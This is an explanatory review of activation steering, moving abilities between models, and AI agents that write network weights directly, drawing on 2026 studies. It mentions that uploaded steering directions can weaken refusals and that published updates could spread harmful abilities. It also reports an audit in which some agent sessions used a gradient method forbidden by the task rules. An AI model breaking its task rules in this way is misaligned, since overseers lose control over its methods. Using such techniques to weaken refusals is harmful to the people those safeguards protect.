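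*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, reached a similar conclusion about prompting. It tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used up to 500 target concepts and measured side effects on language, knowledge, maths, bias, refusals and truthfulness. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the best prompting method without causing more side effects overall. The table shows some results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2. The gain is for English prompts, and the losses are for English and then for the average of Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

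| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Average difference, as in the tone example | 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |

The average difference did worst here, with a third of prompting's gain and much larger losses. A-PSR, which learns its direction by training and varies the strength from token to token, had the strongest effect but often made replies stray from the question. The comparison covers only two fairly small models, and most methods acted on a single layer, so other set-ups may do better. But a prompt is the better first choice for someone who only wants to change the tone of a model that follows instructions.

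Steering often causes unintended changes even when the text still reads well. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They could steer about 50 of the behaviours in each model, and for each of these they found the range of strengths that did not produce garbled text. They then generated about 128,000 replies per model, using five strengths within each range, and had a separate model score every reply on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

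Steering had a significant side effect in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the side effects.

Many of the side effects followed one pattern, in which replies became either longer and more explanatory or shorter and plainer. Others were harder to predict. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in these effects. It also did not predict changes in refusals, so a company that steers a model's tone has to test its refusals again. Ong and colleagues had more success with a method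 that estimates how a direction propagates through the model's later layers. Before any steering, it correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of cases.

### Public libraries and what people use them for

Several kinds of free software support steering. The most basic libraries let a user run their own code between two layers of an open-weight model to record or change activations. Toolkits add ready-made steering methods and a common way to combine and compare them. Evaluation suites, such as the one from Yang and colleagues, measure side effects. Researchers also publish finished directions and autoencoders for particular models, so others don't have to make their own. The fast programs companies use to serve many customers at once have offered little access to activations, but add-ons now provide some.

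Small steering experiments can run on a laptop. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, used a MacBook to steer Qwen3-1.7B into writing everything in capitals. Makwana derived the steering direction from a few words, using a published tool that translates activations into the words they are likely to lead to. The method worked well for simple habits but was brittle for behaviours that a few words cannot capture. Larger projects take more tuning. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes how the financial technology company Ramp found a 7-billion-parameter model too unstable, moved to one with 27 billion, and tried 1,280 configurations to choose the layer and steering strength.

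Interpretability researchers use steering to test whether a pattern affects behaviour or merely accompanies it, which they could not do with a prompt alone. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on faulty computer code. When they turned it up on a correct program, Claude produced a false error message. When they turned it down on a faulty program, Claude gave the output that the program would have produced without the fault.

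Related tools can help people check a model before they use it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the output weights of single neurons, which write into the residual stream, as steering directions. These worked about as well as directions found by training. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

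For controlling style, steering's main advantage over prompting is that its strength can be adjusted continuously. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes adjusting the length of replies by degrees and suggests giving each group of customers its own settings for brevity and technical detail. Goodfire presents steering as an addition to prompting and recommends fine-tuning for new knowledge, which steering cannot supply.

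### Steering through a service

A company could let customers steer a model without giving them its weights. The safest version would offer a few settings that the company had tested, such as warmth or brevity, with limits on their strength. A searchable catalogue of features would expose more of what the model represents. If customers could read activations and upload their own steering directions, they would have much of the control that open-weight users have, including the ability to weaken refusals.

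Goodfire sold a catalogue-based service, the Ember API, which launched in December 2024 and gave access to two open-weight Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, customers could find and edit features, see which ones were active in their own data, and save the resulting versions of the model. Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from the catalogue, but considered requests from safety researchers who wanted to study them. It also filtered the model's inputs and outputs, which matters because a harmless-looking feature can still affect refusals.

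Goodfire had withdrawn this API by February 2026. Its later platform, Silico, is available on request to companies that want to understand and debug their own models. Guide Labs, another interpretability company, opened a platform called Clarity in June 2026. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes it as an invitation-only research preview. Clarity runs on the company's own model, Steerling-8B, which supports steering, according to *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated 2026). These are specialist services built on fairly small or openly available models. Among leading closed models, Golden Gate Claude appears to be the closest the public has come to such a service, but users could not adjust the strength of its single steered feature.

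## Moving an ability from one model to another

A steering direction normally comes from the model it steers. In capability transplant, researchers take directions, weight differences or whole weight matrices from one model and put them into another, so that the second model gains an ability without the training that produced it. This is useful to developers, who otherwise have to repeat their fine-tuning for each new model release. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that most work on moving steering directions between models has dealt with safety behaviour, jailbreaks (ways around a model's refusals) or style. However, researchers have also transplanted harmless abilities, such as a language or school maths. Transplants can work well between closely related models, although some of the reported gains are less impressive than they appear.

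### Adding and subtracting training

The simplest method comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Fine-tuning changes a model's weights from θ_before to θ_after. The difference,

τ = θ_after − θ_before

has one number for every weight and is known as a task vector. Adding several task vectors to one model can combine their skills, and subtracting one can weaken a behaviour such as toxic writing.

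Combining several fine-tuned models in this way is a form of model merging. Its main difficulty is interference. If a maths update raises a weight by 0.3 and a translation update lowers it by 0.2, the weight rises by 0.1 in the merged model, which may suit neither task. Later methods reduce such conflicts by trimming the updates or dropping parts of them.

### A language update for Hassaniya

Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic spoken mainly in Mauritania, has little text available for training. In *Enemray*, Ahmed (2026) built a Hassaniya chat model from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 E4B. Gemma 4 E4B comes in two versions: a base model, which has only been pretrained, and an instruction-tuned model, which Google trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions.

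Training the instruction-tuned model directly on Hassaniya text could have eroded its skills as an assistant. Ahmed therefore trained the base model, using 11,629 documents that included stories, news and poetry, about 20.9 million tokens in all. The training used LoRA add-ons in 12 of the model's 42 layers. Ahmed then added the resulting change to the instruction-tuned model at a strength of 0.7:

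θ_grafted = θ_instruct + 0.7 × (θ_base+Hassaniya − θ_base)

With three invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Base model after Hassaniya training | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Language update | +0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.55 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Instruction-tuned model after the graft | 0.69 | −0.40 | 0.73 |

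The first weight now reflects both kinds of training. The second keeps its change from instruction tuning, and only the language update changes the third. A strength below 1 disturbs the instruction-tuned model less but also weakens the language update. Ahmed chose 0.7 without comparing other values.

After the graft, Ahmed trained the model further on 46,532 conversations, nearly all of them Hassaniya data. Every stage ran on one data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. The finished model translated from English into Hassaniya better than the original instruction-tuned model, scoring 12.6 against 8.8 on a measure of overlap with human translations. It also beat models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. It kept 95.5 per cent of the original's accuracy in school maths, but its score for writing code fell from 88.4 to 74.4 per cent.

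These scores do not show how much the graft contributed, because Ahmed tested only the finished model. The tests also left out refusals.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) measured the transfer of language ability on its own in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on Turkish examples and added the resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This raised the newer model's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2 per cent, the same as the fine-tuned older model's. A Malagasy update raised the score from 27.6 to 32.3 per cent, but a Sinhala update lowered it from 33.0 to 32.3 per cent, probably because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the model that supplied the update.

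*Chat Vector* (2023) describes adding the weight changes from instruction tuning to Llama 2 models that already had extra training in Traditional Chinese or Korean. This enabled the models to follow instructions.

### Why the models need a shared origin

Adding a weight difference makes sense only if each weight has roughly the same role in both models. Two models trained from different random starting weights can learn the same skill but store it in different places. Suppose an update adds 0.2 to a weight of neuron 1 and subtracts 0.1 from a weight of neuron 2. If an unrelated model has the two neurons in the opposite order, the equivalent update is −0.1 for neuron 1 and +0.2 for neuron 2. The original update would move both weights in the wrong direction. Ahmed's graft avoids this problem because the instruction-tuned model started from the base model's weights.

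Moving task vectors between models without a shared origin can reduce accuracy. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested two image models with the same design but different main training data. Adding one model's task vectors to the other lowered the receiving model's average accuracy on eight tasks from 62.2 to 54.2 per cent. The two models organised images in similar ways, but their individual activations did not match.

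Son and colleagues then translated the task vectors before adding them. They ran a few examples through both models and calculated two rotations for each layer. One, R_in, lines up the numbers entering the layer in the two models. The other, R_out, lines up the gradients at its output, which measure how changes there would affect the error. The translated update for a layer is

τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

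In the example with two neurons, the rotations would swap the positions back. With five examples per class, the translated updates raised average accuracy to 80.0 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for fine-tuning the second model directly. Calculation can therefore replace only part of what a shared origin provides.

Transfer can fail even between models with a shared origin. Lin and colleagues took five copies of OLMo 2 7B from successive points in its main training and fine-tuned each on the same maths examples. They then added the weight changes from fine-tuning each copy to the other copies. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems that the earliest and latest copies solved.

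| Update added | Earliest copy (1) | Latest copy (5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 65.5 |
| From copy 1 | – | 19.6 |
| From copy 2 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| From copy 3 | 14.3 | 70.3 |
| From copy 4 | 11.8 | 77.1 |
| From copy 5 | 11.9 | – |
| Own fine-tuning instead | 45.1 | 75.5 |

The latest copy did slightly better with the adjacent copy's update than with its own fine-tuning, but updates from the two earliest copies ruined its maths. All these updates have the right format and load without errors, so only testing can reveal a bad match.

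### Copying selected components

In *Beyond Learning* (February 2026), Yoon, Yoo and colleagues copied whole weight matrices between related models instead of adding weight differences. They used two pairs: Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. For each test condition, the higher-scoring model supplied the matrices.

Yoon and colleagues chose which matrices to copy by running both models on the same inputs and measuring the average size of each matrix's output. They ranked the matrices by how much this size differed between the models, then copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 into the weaker model without any further training.

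The test had 50 maths questions and was repeated with five limits on answer length. The table gives the number of correct answers for three of those limits, with whichever number of copied matrices worked best.

| Models and answer limit | Weaker model | Stronger model | After transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, 32 tokens | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Phi, 128 tokens | 8 | 15 | 13 |
| Phi, 512 tokens | 18 | 20 | 20 |
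| Gemma, 32 tokens | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma, 128 tokens | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Gemma, 512 tokens | 3 | 15 | 7 |

In the first result, the transplant gained three correct answers, where the gap between the models had been one. Yoon and colleagues describe this as a doubling of accuracy and a 300 per cent recovery of the gap. If each of the three changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all three would have been gains one time in eight. Yoon and colleagues also report the best of five settings on the same questions, which makes a lucky result even more likely.

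The scoring also counted only answers in a required format, so some gains may reflect better formatting instead of better maths. The 50 questions came from a set of 500, so a larger test would have been easy to arrange. The results show that closely related models can exchange dozens of matrices and still work, but not that the chosen matrices contain the maths ability, especially as the study did not compare them with matrices chosen at random.

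Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, select much smaller parts. They compared general and maths-specialised versions of Qwen2.5 and found that the largest activation differences were concentrated in fewer than 5 per cent of channels, the individual outputs of a matrix. The top 1 per cent of channels for English maths and for Arabic maths overlapped by only about a quarter. Their method adds weight differences for the selected channels, which needs no training, and then fine-tunes the model on about 1,500 examples per ability.

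### UNLOCK and the Master Key Hypothesis

UNLOCK, which Balasubramanian and colleagues published in April 2026, moves a direction between models of different sizes. As in ordinary steering, the direction is an average difference in activations, in this case between a condition where the source model shows an ability and one where it does not.

The next step is to translate that direction for the target model, which may use a different number of activations per token. UNLOCK runs both models on the same questions, keeps the main patterns in which each model's activations vary, and fits a linear map between them. Suppose the source has two numbers per token and the target has three. If the map turns (1, 0) into (0, 2, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0, 0), the direction (2, 1) becomes

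2 × (0, 2, 1) + 1 × (1, 0, 0) = (1, 4, 2)

UNLOCK then steers the target along the translated direction at every layer, rescaling the activations to keep their original overall size.

The method is based on the Master Key Hypothesis, which holds that abilities correspond to directions within a small part of a model's activation space, and that linear maps can carry them between models. In support, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the activation differences were concentrated in about 4 to 12 dimensions, although the models had at least 1,024. A map that kept too many dimensions could carry over unwanted habits. In two examples, the target model answered English questions in Chinese.

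The first experiment transferred step-by-step reasoning from Qwen1.5-14B to Qwen1.5-7B. The 14B model ran with two prompts, one asking only for the answer and the other asking it to reason step by step. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy on three sets of maths problems, of which MATH is the hardest.

| Qwen1.5-7B | MATH | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for the answer | 8.0% | 9.2% | 44.0% |
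| Asked only for the answer, with UNLOCK | 20.1% | 56.0% | 70.3% |
| Asked to reason step by step | 17.9% | 64.4% | 73.0% |

UNLOCK raised the MATH score from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent, a large gain, but a step-by-step prompt alone reached 17.9 per cent and did better than UNLOCK on the other two tests. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a direction can switch on step-by-step reasoning than that users need UNLOCK to get it.

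The result of the second experiment was harder to match with a prompt, because every model was already instructed to reason step by step. The source was a pair of Qwen3-4B models, one from before post-training (the further training that follows a model's main training) and one from after it. Transferring the difference between them to Qwen3-14B-Base raised its accuracy on AGIEval Math from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for the post-trained 14-billion-parameter model. Across four maths tests, the average gain over the base model was 6.4 percentage points.

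However, the smaller post-trained model that helped supply the direction scored 75.6 per cent on AGIEval Math by itself, so using that model directly would have worked better on that test. The comparison with the larger post-trained model may also be too favourable to UNLOCK, because Balasubramanian and colleagues tested all models without their usual chat format and limited the length of their answers.

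### Latent abilities and absent ones

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK brings out latent abilities but cannot create absent ones. The best evidence comes from two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. These are their GSM8K scores:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only for the answer | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Asked only for the answer, with UNLOCK from the other model | 9.5% | 60.1% |
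| Asked to reason step by step | 13.3% | 66.6% |
| Instruction-tuned version, asked to reason step by step | 60.3% | 87.6% |

The small model could solve few of these problems even with a step-by-step prompt, yet its direction raised the larger model's score from 3.0 to 60.1 per cent. Most of that ability must already have been in the larger model. The larger model's direction barely improved the smaller one, although a model of that size can learn to solve such problems through instruction tuning.

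The conclusion is somewhat circular. If an ability counts as latent whenever prompting or steering can bring it out, any ability that UNLOCK brings out is latent by definition. A fair test needs another way to tell beforehand whether the model has the ability. Prompts provide one for step-by-step reasoning. They predict the Gemma results well, but not the second Qwen experiment, where steering brought out maths ability that the prompt had not. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are incomplete.

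The conclusion does not extend to weight differences. If Ahmed had added the Hassaniya update at full strength to the base model it came from, the result would have been exactly the trained model:

θ_base + (θ_base+Hassaniya − θ_base) = θ_base+Hassaniya

A weight difference would carry everything the model had learned, including any words that were new to it. It is uncertain how much of this new knowledge still works in a different model.

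The Llama results suggest that an update's source can matter a great deal. Llama 3.0's own instruction tuning raised its MATH score from 17.3 to 28.8 per cent, but adding Llama 3.1's instruction-tuning difference to the same base model raised it to 44.7 per cent. The newer update may have added maths skill, or it may have been better at bringing out skill the older model already had. However, the earliest OLMo copy improved much more from its own fine-tuning than from any transplanted update, so a weak target may be unable to use an update even when it could learn the same skill through fine-tuning.

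None of these studies transplanted a skill known to be completely missing from the target. Even Gemma 4 could translate some Hassaniya before Ahmed's training. Updates trained on invented facts or an invented language would be a cleaner test.

For safety testing, the small Gemma model's effect on the larger one is the most important of these results. A developer who tests an open-weight model only as released could underestimate what others can bring out of it with the help of even a much weaker model.

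### Which models can supply an ability

Transplants between open models let people reuse expensive training with little extra computation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Turkish once, using four data-centre processors, and could then transfer the result by adding and subtracting weights. This could help speakers of less common languages keep up with new models. It could also spread harmful abilities if someone trained them into one open model and published the update.

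Outsiders cannot use a closed model as a source, because weight differences and component transplants require its weights and UNLOCK requires its activations. The developer can still use these methods internally. Customers may be able to distill a closed model by training another model to imitate its answers, but this requires training for each new model.

Open weights do not guarantee a usable source either. Calculating a weight difference requires the model from both before and after the training, and some developers publish only the finished version. Ahmed has not released the Hassaniya model because some of its training data came with restrictions on commercial use or redistribution. Others therefore cannot extract its language update, even though Gemma 4 is open.

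## AI agents that write weights directly

In weight-space programming, an AI agent reads a network's weights and works out new ones itself, without gradient training. A capability transplant, by contrast, needs a source model that already has the ability. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) introduced the term on 2 November 2026, and within weeks other researchers had published replications, benchmarks and objections. In one follow-up, an agent wrote exact 20-digit multiplication into small open-weight models that could not do it before. Agents are good at this when a short program can solve the task, but they are much less reliable at changing what a model has learned from data.

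### Reading, repairing and writing small networks

Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave GPT-6 Astra, a closed model from OpenAI, the weights of several small game-playing networks that had the same design and differed only in their weights. Astra read 17,253 weights without running any code and correctly identified, with 99 per cent confidence, a network that played Breakout, a paddle-and-ball game. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra could also identify whether small language models had been trained on Python code, English or Japanese written in Latin letters.

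Takehi and colleagues had trained another network to control a simulated car, using about a billion steps of reinforcement learning, but the car got stuck on a slope and failed all 256 trial runs. Astra received the weights, a description of the level and information about one failed attempt. It changed 3.5 per cent of the weights in a single reply (*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, 2026). The car then backed up and jumped over the obstacle.

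Astra also wrote networks from scratch, starting with every weight at zero. Its first Breakout network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same design after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They think the trained network was a weak baseline, since other researchers have reported about 679 after better-tuned training. The networks Astra wrote also averaged 515 on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not recalling a published network.

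The eight original experiments vary in strength. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing complete logs but points out that some experiments cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four correct answers.

### Why Qwen's maths score rose sixfold

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to improve the maths ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open-weight model with 0.8 billion parameters. This time Astra could use Python and run the model. It edited 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and its score on the easier GSM8K rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent.

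Astra had found a fault that trapped the model in loops, where it repeated its reasoning instead of reaching an answer. The model's own documentation warns about these loops. A rough formula shows how much they can cost:

score = share of answers that finish × accuracy of the finished answers

Suppose a model finishes only 16 per cent of its answers and gets half of those right. It scores 0.16 × 0.5, or 8 per cent. If an edit lets it finish 96 per cent and it still gets half of those right, its score rises to 48 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a score can rise sixfold without the model getting any better at maths.

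Other evidence supports this explanation. The same edit tripled the model's score on a test of following instructions, which an edit that added only maths would not do. Goworek and colleagues report that the maths gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how randomly the program picks each token. An audit described in Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) found that changing the configuration also recovers much of the performance. The model therefore probably already had most of the maths ability before the edit. For users with the same problem, it makes sense to try changing the settings first, since they are easier to reverse than an edit.

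### Adding an ability the model lacked

In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) aimed to add abilities that a model lacked, rather than unblock ones it already had. The work, done at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it.

The transplant studies had no independent way to tell whether an ability was missing. Rivadeneira Quintero set a criterion before the main experiments. On reasoning tasks, an ability counted as absent if the model scored no more than five percentage points above chance when it answered directly, when it reasoned step by step, and when the prompt explained the algorithm. One task was to track who holds which object after a series of swaps. With three objects, Qwen scored 38.0 per cent with the algorithm in its prompt, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. On long multiplications,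 it answered 0.3 per cent correctly even when it reasoned step by step.

The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 5.5. It could analyse the weights without limit but could run only 50 passes through the model, each covering up to 512 prompts. The rules prohibited gradient training and fitting weights to example answers. For multiplication, object tracking and a puzzle about liars, the agent had a manual of designs that had worked in earlier sessions. For two other tasks, the manual stated what to compute but not how, so the agent designed the solution itself.

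In nearly every session, the agent left the original weights alone and added new attention heads and neurons inside the existing layers. A gate controls almost every added group. With h for the residual stream, m(h) for what the new parts compute and g(h) for the gate, the stream becomes

h′ = h + g(h) m(h)

Suppose one measurement of the stream is 5 when the prompt is a multiplication question in the expected wording, and at most 1 on other text. A gate that outputs 1 when the measurement is above 3 and 0 when it is below 3 switches the new parts on only for the multiplication question. On other text the new parts add zero, so every later layer receives the same numbers as before the edit. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds its vector to every text.

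In a first set of sessions, the agent wrote addition into two Qwen models. One version used 330 neurons and 90 attention heads in six layers. It detects the question, finds the length of the two numbers, fetches the two digits for the current column, works out the carry and writes the resulting digit. In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so the carry is 1 and the tens digit is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. A language model writes the 8 first, so the added parts have to work out the carry from the columns on the right before the model writes those digits.

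The weights these agents write for addition can carry a digit across only a limited number of columns. In 444,445 + 555,555, the carry from the last column passes through five columns that each add up to 9. A run of five to eight such columns, depending on the session, can produce a wrong answer. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a run of five occurs at a given place about once in 100,000 cases. A test on random numbers can easily miss this fault.

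### What the sealed tests found

Before each stage, Rivadeneira Quintero finalized the practice and test problems, the hypotheses and the rules for judging them, and recorded digital fingerprints of the files. The agent saw only the practice problems. It could use up a pass to learn its accuracy on a separate validation set, without seeing the questions in that set. After the sessions, a frozen program ran the final test once.

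In the multiplication sessions, the agent could run the model on numbers of up to six digits. The finished models made no errors on the longer multiplications in the final test, which went up to 20 digits. In the addition sessions, the agent worked with numbers of up to 12 digits, and all ten edited models made no errors on numbers of up to 30 digits.

The table gives results for Qwen as percentages, averaged over the sessions that produced a working edit. The LoRA model used for comparison was trained on 25,600 examples, the most the agent could cover in its 50 passes. The original model's scores come from a separate set of similar questions.

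| Task | Original | Agent's edit | LoRA | Edit, reworded questions | LoRA, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | at most 2 | 100.0 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Tracking seven objects | 14.0 | 99.2 | 80.9 | 92.7 | 28.5 |
| Puzzle about liars | 52.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 55.8 |
| Does a walk end where it began? | 50.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| True-or-false expressions | 78.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 97.3 |

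LoRA did nearly as well as the agent's edits on several tasks when the wording stayed the same, but the edits were clearly better when the model had to extend a rule to longer numbers or handle new sentences.

Rivadeneira Quintero then combined five of the edits in one Qwen model. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, rose from 19.95 to 41.05, while the larger, related 7-billion-parameter model scored at most 35.01. The gain came entirely from the six tasks the edits covered, so it does not show that the smaller model became better at reasoning in general. The score averages 24 tasks, each rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect answers as 100, so raising one task from chance to perfect adds about 4.2 points. Perfect answers on the six edited tasks would have added 21.37 points, and the actual gain was 21.10. On the other 18 tasks, the edited model got the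 same questions right as before. The Gemma model showed the same pattern, rising from 10.25 to 32.86.

The edited models' predictions also matched the original models' exactly on 1,023,000 tokens of unrelated text from Wikipedia articles, with a KL divergence of 0. The LoRA versions had a KL divergence of 0.13 for Qwen and 1.18 for Gemma.

The zero result depends on comparing models in the same number format. The edited models use 32-bit numbers, while the released ones use 16-bit numbers. In this test, a routine format change without any edit altered Qwen's most likely next token in about 2.4 per cent of places in ordinary text, more than adding five new abilities did.

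### What failed

Of the 50 sessions on multiplication and reasoning, five reached the 12-hour limit without a result. Four of the other 45 produced edits with side effects. One changed the most likely next token at 0.44% of positions, and another lowered the instruction-following score by 2.2 points. The combined models do not include edits from these four sessions. In Gemma, the multiplication edits interfered with the object-tracking edits, so its combined model cannot do long multiplication.

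The edits also depend on how a question is worded. Although the manual had described in general terms the kinds of rewording used in the final test, the worst session still fell to 76.8 per cent on one task. An earlier edit for tracking objects had failed almost completely on reworded questions. Hardware also mattered, as three of the five edited Qwen models gave the original model's wrong answer to a sample multiplication when run on a laptop.

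Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, found the same weakness with simpler tasks. They gave agents 16 examples of a task, such as naming antonyms or capitals, and 50 runs to write it into Qwen2.5-0.5B. The finished edits were about as accurate as fine-tuning. But when the questions appeared in a question-and-answer format the agent had not seen, accuracy after one agent's edits fell to 13 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when the examples were put in the prompt instead. Telling the agent in advance that it would be scored on four wordings raised its average across them from 32 to 78 per cent. Much of the weakness therefore came from what the researchers had asked for.

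### Programs in network form

Networks that agents write look quite different from trained ones. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, asked nine AI models to write networks for 20 families of unpublished games. In the networks that the four best models designed themselves, 93 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann describes them as programs in network form. They solved 68 to 90 per cent of the test episodes, while ordinary Python programs by the same four models solved 97 to 100 per cent.

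Goworek and colleagues confirmed this by having two agents translate Astra's Breakout network into Python without running the network. Both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network tracked where the ball would land and moved the paddle there, regardless of the bricks.

There is no obvious short program for recognising handwritten digits, and Astra's networks averaged 50 per cent accuracy on the task. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 per cent, and training a network of the same size gives 97 per cent.

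Some edits make more use of what a network has already learned. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui et al., 2026) describes an edit to a small network that turns commands such as "walk twice" into actions. Its training data included "jump" only on its own, and it could not use the word in longer commands. The network could already combine other words, so an agent only had to connect the new one. The agent wrote a program that set the numbers for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the new action. Changing 257 weights raised accuracy on the longer commands from 0 to 99.8 per cent.

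### Understanding or guessing

Researchers disagree about how much an agent understands when it reads weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026; not the Ahmed behind the Hassaniya model) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on small image classifiers. Claude recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of vehicle and animal pictures. Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs without changing what it could do. Claude still identified which outputs belonged together, but it named them in CIFAR-10's usual order, and every class pair it interpreted was wrong. It also misidentified three networks trained on pictures of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks.

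Ahmed found no sign that Claude traced the computation through the middle of the network, and concludes that it combined accurate local calculations with guesses based on familiar datasets. Most of these tests were run only once, and none covered Astra or editing.

Astra's reading of game networks has a similar limit. In the original experiment, each input stood for a known kind of object on a known square of the board, so a person could also learn much of the game from a simple heat map of the first layer. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra the weights. It found where the objects were but mostly missed the rules. In a game about hitting moles, for example, it located all nine holes but did not identify the action that hits a mole.

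Ahmed also warns that an agent may find a successful edit by search rather than understanding. Search is unlikely to explain the multiplication result, because the agent could use its fifty passes for some trial and error but could never run 20-digit numbers. However, an audit found that 21 of 55 sessions had used small numerical searches to set some values. Of these, 13 used a gradient method that broke the rules as written, but none used the answers to the tasks.

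However, the agent needed to understand only part of the model. It had to work out how the model represents digits and where the components it added could read those digits and write the answer. It did not need to know how the model itself handles arithmetic, because the multiplication method came from the agent and its manual.

### Why WeightBench gives a less impressive picture

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested agents on 42 tasks, using networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion parameters. They score each attempt from 0 to 1 by

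gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit cost) × (1 − 0.1 × computing cost)

where the gain is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, and damage is the loss in other abilities. Suppose an edit achieves 60 per cent of the possible gain, lowers other abilities by 10 per cent and has costs of 0.5 each. Its score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.43.

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
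|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Telling impossible edits from hard ones | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from zero | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |
| Average on the 38 shared tasks | 0.546 | 0.568 |

Claude averaged 0.535 across all 42 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol did not attempt four of the repair tasks. The scores are lower bounds because runs that the automatic checks flagged count as zero until someone reviews them. Even so, no agent repaired a language model nearly as well as a solution fitted with gradients.

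Several differences in the tasks explain how agents could do so poorly on WeightBench and so well in the EPFL study. Multiplication and object tracking have exact algorithms, and the EPFL agent could build one alongside the existing weights. Repairing a language model means changing behaviour that training has spread through those weights. WeightBench also tightly limits the size of an edit and treats adding knowledge the model never had as infeasible. The EPFL agent had a manual and several hours for the work, and in one multiplication session it added 76 million numbers, including zeros, to Qwen. The EPFL study therefore shows that an agent can add some abilities a model lacks, but not that it could do so within WeightBench's limits.

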